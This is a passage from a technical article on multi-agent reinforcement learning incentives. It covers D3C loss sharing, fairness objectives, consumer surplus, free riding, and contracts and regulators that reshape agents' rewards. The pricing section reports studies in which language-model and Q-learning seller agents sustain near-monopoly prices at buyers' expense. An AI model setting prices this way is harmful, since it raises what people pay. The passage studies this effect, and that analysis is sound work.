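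The game also shows that units can change which outcome has the lowest total loss. As Gemp and colleagues note, agent 1's true loss might be $2x_1^2$, mistakenly recorded at half its size. With the true loss, the total is lowest at the equilibrium, and no sacrifice is needed.

Their paper also contains a bound for the worst-off agent. It replaces the sums in the local price of anarchy with the largest single loss, and with an unlimited $\bar\mu$ the bound is

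$$1 + \Delta t\,\text{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{d}{dt}\log \max_i f_i^A(x)\right).$$

If a step changes two agents' losses from 50 and 49 to 55 and 39, the total falls and the ordinary local ratio is 1, but the largest loss grows by 10% and this bound is about 1.1. D3C does not use this bound because it does not split into one term per agent, so the agents would have to find out which of them is worst off.

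The bound also applies to mixed losses, which can be misleading because mixing preserves the total loss but not the largest one. In the earlier three-agent example, losses of 10, 20 and 30 became mixed losses of 30, 18.5 and 11.5, so the agent with the smallest actual loss appeared to be the worst off. If mixing changes only what the programs learn from and nobody makes real transfers, agents could lower the bound without helping anyone.

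### Fair objectives in Markov games

Recent work builds fairness into the objective. Xu, Braud and colleagues trained seven agents in Clean Up to maximize either the sum of their expected returns or the sum of the logarithms of those returns, which corresponds to Nash welfare. Agents trained on the logarithms collected about 120 apples per episode, while those trained on the plain sum collected about 40. With the plain sum, only two agents learned to harvest, and the Gini coefficient was near 0.8, where 0 means everyone gets the same and a value close to 1 means one agent gets nearly everything.

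Fully optimizing the sum yields a total at least as high as fully optimizing a fair objective, so the agents trained on the sum had learned badly. Xu and colleagues suggest that these agents found it hard to learn from their own actions because they received the others' rewards whatever they did. The difference reward addresses the same problem. In another comparison, agents that gave the others' logarithms a weight of 0.7 collected more than agents that weighted all logarithms equally.

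The experiment was small, and training lasted only 300,000 steps. Apples grew back fast enough that the seven agents rarely had to compete for them. The method also has no proof of convergence. The results show that a fair objective can be easier to learn from, but they don't show how much fairness reduces total reward when learning works well.

A later paper by some of the same researchers supplies a proof for a related method. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, maximize the sum over agents of

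$$\frac{V_i^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha},$$

where $V_i$ is agent $i$'s expected return plus a small constant that keeps it positive, and the logarithm takes over at $\alpha = 1$. Here $\alpha$ sets how much fairness matters. An improvement for agent $i$ counts with weight $1/V_i^\alpha$. If one agent expects 10 and another 40, a small gain for the poorer agent counts equally at $\alpha = 0$, four times as much at $\alpha = 1$ and sixteen times as much at $\alpha = 2$. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, only the worst-off agent matters.

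In the idealized version of the algorithm, the agents update their policies one after another, and no round of updates lowers the fair objective. The objective converges, and the policies approach Nash equilibria of the game in which every agent maximizes that objective. Such an equilibrium can still be only a local optimum, like the one the two drones got stuck in. In Clean Up and Common Harvest, the practical versions achieved a higher total reward and fairer outcomes than the same algorithms trained to maximize the sum of rewards.

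Someone still has to choose $\alpha$. *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026) reports that Mandal and Gan (2022) compared common fairness objectives for multi-agent reinforcement learning and found that only Nash welfare satisfied all their axioms. For other values of $\alpha$, changing one agent's units changes the objective, so the agents' rewards must be comparable.

### People outside the group

All these measures count only the agents in the game. Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs nothing to make. If they sell amounts $q_1$ and $q_2$, the price is $1 - q_1 - q_2$. Seller 1's profit is $q_1(1 - q_1 - q_2)$, which is highest at $q_1 = (1 - q_2)/2$. At equilibrium, each therefore sells 1/3 at a price of 1/3, and their joint profit is 2/9.

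If the sellers pool their profits, they sell 1/2 in total at a price of 1/2, and their joint profit rises to 1/4. The buyers' surplus, the difference between what the product is worth to them and what they pay, is half the square of the amount sold, so it falls from 2/9 to 1/8.

The same happens gradually as each seller keeps a smaller share $s$ of its profit and gives the rest to the other. Each sells $s/(1+2s)$.

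| Share kept | Price | Joint profit | Buyers' surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.33 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.444 |
| 75% | 0.40 | 0.240 | 0.180 | 0.420 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

If only the sellers are counted, the price of anarchy is $(1/4)/(2/9) = 9/8$ without sharing and 1 when they split their profits equally. If buyers are counted too, the maximum total surplus is 1/2, reached at a price of zero. The price of anarchy is still 9/8 without sharing, but equal sharing raises it to 4/3.

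Perfect efficiency among the agents can therefore harm everyone else. D3C cannot distinguish this market from a traffic jam. If the sellers start at the pooled amounts and learn selfishly, competition lowers their profits, and the rule responds by having them share profits. A designer could add the buyers' surplus to the group objective, but D3C agents have access only to the rewards they broadcast to one another.

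### What pricing agents have learned

Sellers that learn can keep prices high without sharing any profits. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, simulated two sellers of the same product, where the cheaper one gets all the customers. Leaving out the UCB algorithm, prices ended up near cost in 20 of 21 pairings of conventional learning algorithms after ten million rounds. UCB held prices near the maximum when it played against itself.

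Low regret alone does not guarantee competitive prices in this market, because some coarse correlated equilibria have high prices. A stricter standard does guarantee them. A seller meets it if it would not have done better by replacing one price with another every time it charged the first. If both sellers meet this standard, their profits stay close to the competitive level.

Language models that set one price per round after reading the raw price history, including the rival's prices, could keep prices high when competing with each other. Models that periodically chose a probability for each price, based on summaries of their own past profits, moved towards competitive prices. Bichler and colleagues conclude that regulators need to examine how a model is deployed as well as the model and its prompt.

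Sellers' gains also depend on which language model sets the prices. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested four language models as sellers in a four-seller market, using each provider's cheapest version with little or no reasoning. Groups of four Claude sellers captured 79% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit, Gemini groups 72% and DeepSeek groups 24%. GPT groups captured none, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level. Mixing models did not reliably lower the sellers' gains. In mixed markets, Gemini tended to raise the price, but Claude and DeepSeek earned more by charging slightly less.

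The Claude markets look successful if the price of anarchy counts only sellers' profit. Monopoly profit is about 2.5 times competitive profit in this market, but only about 1.14 times what the Claude sellers earned. Under the demand formula that Lee uses, moving from the competitive to the monopoly price raises the sellers' joint profit from 0.33 to 0.80 but cuts buyers' surplus from 1.02 to 0.36.

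Learning agents can reach high prices without threatening to punish a rival. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026), pairs of sellers set prices by Q-learning. Sellers that always faced the same rival earned more than sellers whose rivals changed, and the difference was 27% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. Prices rose about as much when sellers could not see the rival's price, and so could not react to a price cut. One possible explanation is that two learners that keep meeting happen to earn well at the same moments, so both come to overvalue the prices they were charging then. Arslan and colleagues found only partial support for this explanation. Even so, their result means that a platform can influence prices by deciding which sellers meet.

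*When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?* (2026) simulated competing AI providers and also found lower average welfare with learned prices than at the static equilibrium. It could not establish that the sellers were colluding, but buyers pay the higher price with or without collusion.

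## Whether self-interested agents would accept the rule

D3C agents share their losses because someone programmed them to. A self-interested agent, or whoever deploys it, could refuse the method, or join and then ignore part of it. So a rule that helps the group can fail if each agent does better by staying out.

### Four properties and an impossibility theorem

Gemp and colleagues want four properties from any scheme that changes incentives:

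- **Efficiency.** The agents' behavior maximizes social welfare.
- **Budget balance.** The scheme neither creates nor destroys reward.
- **Individual rationality.** Agents want to take part.
- **Incentive compatibility.** The resulting behavior is a Nash equilibrium.

They cite the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem as proof that no mechanism can have all four, and aim to satisfy them approximately.

The theorem itself covers only bilateral trade, in which one seller owns an item, one buyer may want it, and each privately knows what the item is worth to them. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no rule has all four properties if neither side knows in advance whether a trade is worthwhile. Incentive compatibility here means that reporting one's value honestly is an equilibrium.

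Suppose the buyer's and seller's values for an item are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. One rule that makes honesty optimal charges the buyer the seller's stated value and pays the seller the buyer's stated value. If the item is worth 0.3 to the seller and 0.7 to the buyer, the buyer pays 0.3 and the seller receives 0.7, so somebody else must supply the other 0.4. Without a subsidy, the best rule lets the two trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, which achieves about 84% of the possible gain.

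The theorem depends on private information, so it doesn't rule out having all four properties in a game whose payoffs everyone knows. D3C agents broadcast their rewards, and the method assumes they do so truthfully.

### What D3C guarantees

D3C guarantees only budget balance, which holds because each agent's weights sum to 1. Even this guarantee limits which outcomes the agents can reach. Kwon and colleagues show that in the smooth two-player prisoner's dilemma with $c = 1$, budget-balanced mixing can lead both players to cooperation levels above 1/2 or both to levels below 1/2, but never one above and one below. If agents may ignore part of a loss, suitable weights can lead them to any combination of levels.

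D3C pursues efficiency by lowering the local estimate, which can equal 1 even at the worst outcome.

To argue that agents would participate willingly, Gemp and colleagues point to the agents' mostly selfish starting weights, the penalty on mixing (almost unused in practice), and experiments in which agents did better individually with D3C than without it. The experiments are the strongest evidence, but they compare groups where everyone uses D3C with groups where no one does. An agent deciding whether to join needs to know how it would do either way, given what the others do.

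On incentive compatibility, Gemp and colleagues prove that agents reach an equilibrium under any fixed weights if their losses curve strongly enough. But this is an equilibrium of the game with mixed losses. The optimum of the four-driver network, for example, lasts only while drivers count one another's travel time, because a driver who cared only about their own trip could save 15 minutes by taking the shortcut.

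### Sharers against defectors

Gemp and colleagues consider mixed groups in one game, their smooth $n$-player prisoner's dilemma. They state that D3C agents end up with strictly lower losses than selfish agents in the same group.

With $c = 1$, a level of cooperation $x$ towards one player adds $(x-1)^2$ to that player's loss and $x^2$ to each other player's loss. Suppose $m$ players defect by setting all their levels to 0, and the other $k = n - m$ share losses equally among themselves. The sharers also choose 0 towards defectors, since helping them would only add to the sharers' losses. A sharer's level $x$ towards another sharer adds $(k-1)x^2 + (x-1)^2$ to the sharers' total loss, and this amount is lowest at $x = 1/k$.

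A sharer loses 1 for each defector, $(1 - 1/k)^2$ for each of the $k-1$ levels other sharers choose towards it, and $1/k^2$ for each of the $(k-1)^2$ remaining levels between sharers:

$$L_{\text{sharer}} = m + (k-1)\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)^2 + \frac{(k-1)^2}{k^2} = n - 2 + \frac{1}{k}.$$

A defector loses 1 for each of the other $n-1$ players, because none of them cooperates with it, and $1/k^2$ for each of the $k(k-1)$ levels between sharers:

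$$L_{\text{defector}} = (n-1) + \frac{k(k-1)}{k^2} = n - \frac{1}{k}.$$

The difference is $2 - 2/k$ in the sharers' favor. This is twice what the published proof gives, because that proof leaves out the harm that the sharers' cooperation does to defectors. The claim holds only if there are at least two sharers, because a lone sharer has nobody to share with and loses $n - 1$, like everyone else.

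By the same formulas, a defector that joins $k$ existing sharers changes its loss from $n - 1/k$ to $n - 2 + 1/(k+1)$. The loss falls by 1/2 if there is one sharer and by more if there are several. If there are none, joining leaves the loss unchanged. Joining therefore never increases an agent's loss in this game, which is a stronger result than the one Gemp and colleagues state.

It holds because cooperation between two players harms all the others. Defectors suffer that harm and receive none of the benefit. In many other dilemmas, cooperation benefits bystanders. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, use a public goods game in which each of $N$ agents invests an amount $a_i$ between 0 and 1 and receives

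$$\frac{1.2}{N}\sum_j a_j - a_i.$$

With ten agents, investing 1 gives every agent 0.12, including the investor. If $k$ agents share their rewards equally among themselves, together they get back $0.12k$, so they gain from investing only if $k$ is at least nine.

| Ten agents | Smooth prisoner's dilemma, loss | Public goods game, reward |
|---|---|---|
| All share | 8.1 each | 0.2 each |
| Nine share: each sharer | 8.11 | 0.08 |
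| Nine share: the outsider | 9.89 | 1.08 |
| Nobody shares | 9 each | 0 each |

In the public goods game, the outsider's payoff would fall from 1.08 to 0.2 if it joined. None of the nine sharers would leave either, because the remaining eight would stop investing and everyone would get 0. The group can therefore stay at nine sharers and one free rider, though every agent would rather be the free rider.

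Cleanup is closer to this game because anyone can eat the apples that grow when one agent cleans the river. Gemp and colleagues' Cleanup results come from groups in which all five agents used D3C, so they don't show whether a single agent would have gained by opting out.

### Passing on losses without consent

The comparison with defectors assumes they stay out of the scheme altogether. An agent could also pass its own loss to others while ignoring the losses they pass to it. Each agent sets its own row of the mixing matrix, and the recipients cannot refuse its loss.

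Gemp and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, where they compare passing on a loss to stealing. The sender gets immediate relief, and the recipient gets information about how its behavior affects the sender. They write that a market of agents would also need a negotiation phase in which agents can opt in or out. In D3C, the sender can always force the exchange.

In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, an agent can gain by ignoring the losses passed to it. If both players share losses equally, each cooperates at level 1/2 and loses 0.5. Suppose player 1 still passes on half its loss but learns only from its own. It then chooses 0, while player 2 still chooses 1/2, so player 1 loses 0.25 and player 2 loses 1.25. If both ignore the losses they receive, each loses 1, which makes the choice of whether to honor the mixture a prisoner's dilemma too.

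Real payments would prevent players from ignoring what they receive, but a player could still pass on too much of its loss. If player 1 passes on all of its loss and player 2 keeps half, player 1 bears a loss of 0.22 and player 2 a loss of 1.33. If both pass on everything, each bears only the other's loss, so both cooperate fully and each bears a loss of 1, the same as in mutual defection. D3C's update led the players to equal sharing in the experiments, but owners free to set the weights would have a reason to override it.

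### Contracts that anyone can veto

Christoffersen and colleagues add the missing negotiation. Before play starts, one agent proposes a contract that transfers reward between agents depending on their actions. If any agent rejects it, they all play the original game.

In one prisoner's dilemma, each agent loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the cooperator loses 3. A proposed contract makes a defector pay 1.5 to the other agent, so the payments cancel if both defect. Under the contract, an agent loses 1 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting if the other cooperates, and 1.5 by cooperating and 2 by defecting if the other defects. Cooperation is therefore dominant. Both agents accept the contract because each expects to lose 1 with it and 2 without it.

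The veto also removes the advantage of free riding. In the public goods game, the outsider earns 1.08 because the other nine go ahead without it. If a contract needs all ten agents' consent, an agent that refuses earns 0. This result depends on the model allowing only one proposal. Otherwise, the other nine could then sign a smaller contract, which would still earn them 0.08 each.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that, with contracts of this kind, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of any fully observed Markov game achieves the highest total reward. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no agent can gain by deviating, whichever state the game has reached. This excludes empty threats, such as a threat not to clean a river even when the contract makes cleaning worthwhile. The result requires contracts that can specify large enough payments for every combination of state and actions. Agents also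 cannot break a contract, because it changes their rewards automatically.

The proof relies on the proposer's self-interest. The proposer has to give every other agent only as much as that agent would get without a contract, and it keeps the rest. It therefore gains most by proposing a contract that maximizes the total payoff. As Christoffersen and colleagues point out, the proposer then takes the entire gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could add a signing fee of 1. The other agent would lose 2 with or without the contract, and the proposer would lose nothing.

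These contracts have all four properties on Gemp and colleagues' list. This does not contradict the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, because the agents know one another's payoffs.

The reward exchange that Willis and colleagues propose is a simpler contract, but agreeing to it is not always rational. In the game of Chicken, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator 1. A player that expects the other to cooperate anyway would rather refuse the contract, defect and get 4 than accept a contract that ensures cooperation and get 3. This problem does not arise in the prisoner's dilemma, because defection is dominant and both players can predict that they will defect without a contract.

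Willis and colleagues leave enforcement open but describe several options. Courts can enforce contracts between people or companies. Smart contracts, which are programs, can make payments automatically when set conditions are met. Artificial agents could also submit programs that act for them and that inspect or simulate one another before play to check that each will do as agreed.

The players must also agree on how to divide the gains. Willis and colleagues suggest an imaginary extra player, "the lawyer", who collects any reward not needed as an incentive and distributes it among those who cooperated. In a prisoner's dilemma where one player's payoffs are about three times the other's, the players can then receive 8 and 4 instead of 6 each.

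### Transfers that leave nobody worse off

*Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems* (Yan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a regulator instead of a contract. The regulator keeps a balanced budget, taxing some agents and paying others so that every agent does at least as well as it would at a baseline equilibrium.

One of their examples has two agents with the payoffs

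$$f_1 = -(x_1-4)^2 - x_2^2 + 2x_1x_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_2 = -(x_2-4)^2 - 2x_1x_2.$$

At the Nash equilibrium, $x_1 = 4$ and $x_2 = 0$, and the agents' payoffs are 0 and −16. The total payoff is highest at $x_1 = 4$ and $x_2 = 2$, where they get 12 and −20, so agent 2 is worse off by 4. If agent 1 pays agent 2 an amount $4(x_1 + x_2 - 4)$, the best joint choice becomes the equilibrium, and the payment there is 8. The agents then get 4 and −12, so each gains 4 over the original equilibrium.

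Yan and colleagues prove that with three or more agents, the regulator can reach the highest social welfare available without lowering the agents' total payoff below the baseline. With two agents, the total must also be flat in at least one agent's strategy. The outcome with the highest total payoff meets both conditions, so these conditions matter only if the regulator weights some agents' payoffs more heavily than others'. A large enough weight on one agent can push the total down to the baseline, in which case no agent gains, including the favored one.

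The proof requires each agent's payoff to be strictly concave in its own strategy, meaning that the payoff's graph curves downwards. It also requires the total payoff and the regulator's welfare measure to be strictly concave in all strategies together, which excludes games with several local optima.

An agent that is guaranteed not to lose from the rule may also still prefer to stay out. In the public goods game, an agent whose payoff rises from 0 at the baseline to 0.2 would get 1.08 if the others invested without it. The regulator must therefore be able to tax agents that would rather stay out. It must also know what each agent earns at the baseline and at the target. If the agents report these figures themselves, each has a reason to overstate its baseline payoff, and the private information behind the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem becomes a problem again.
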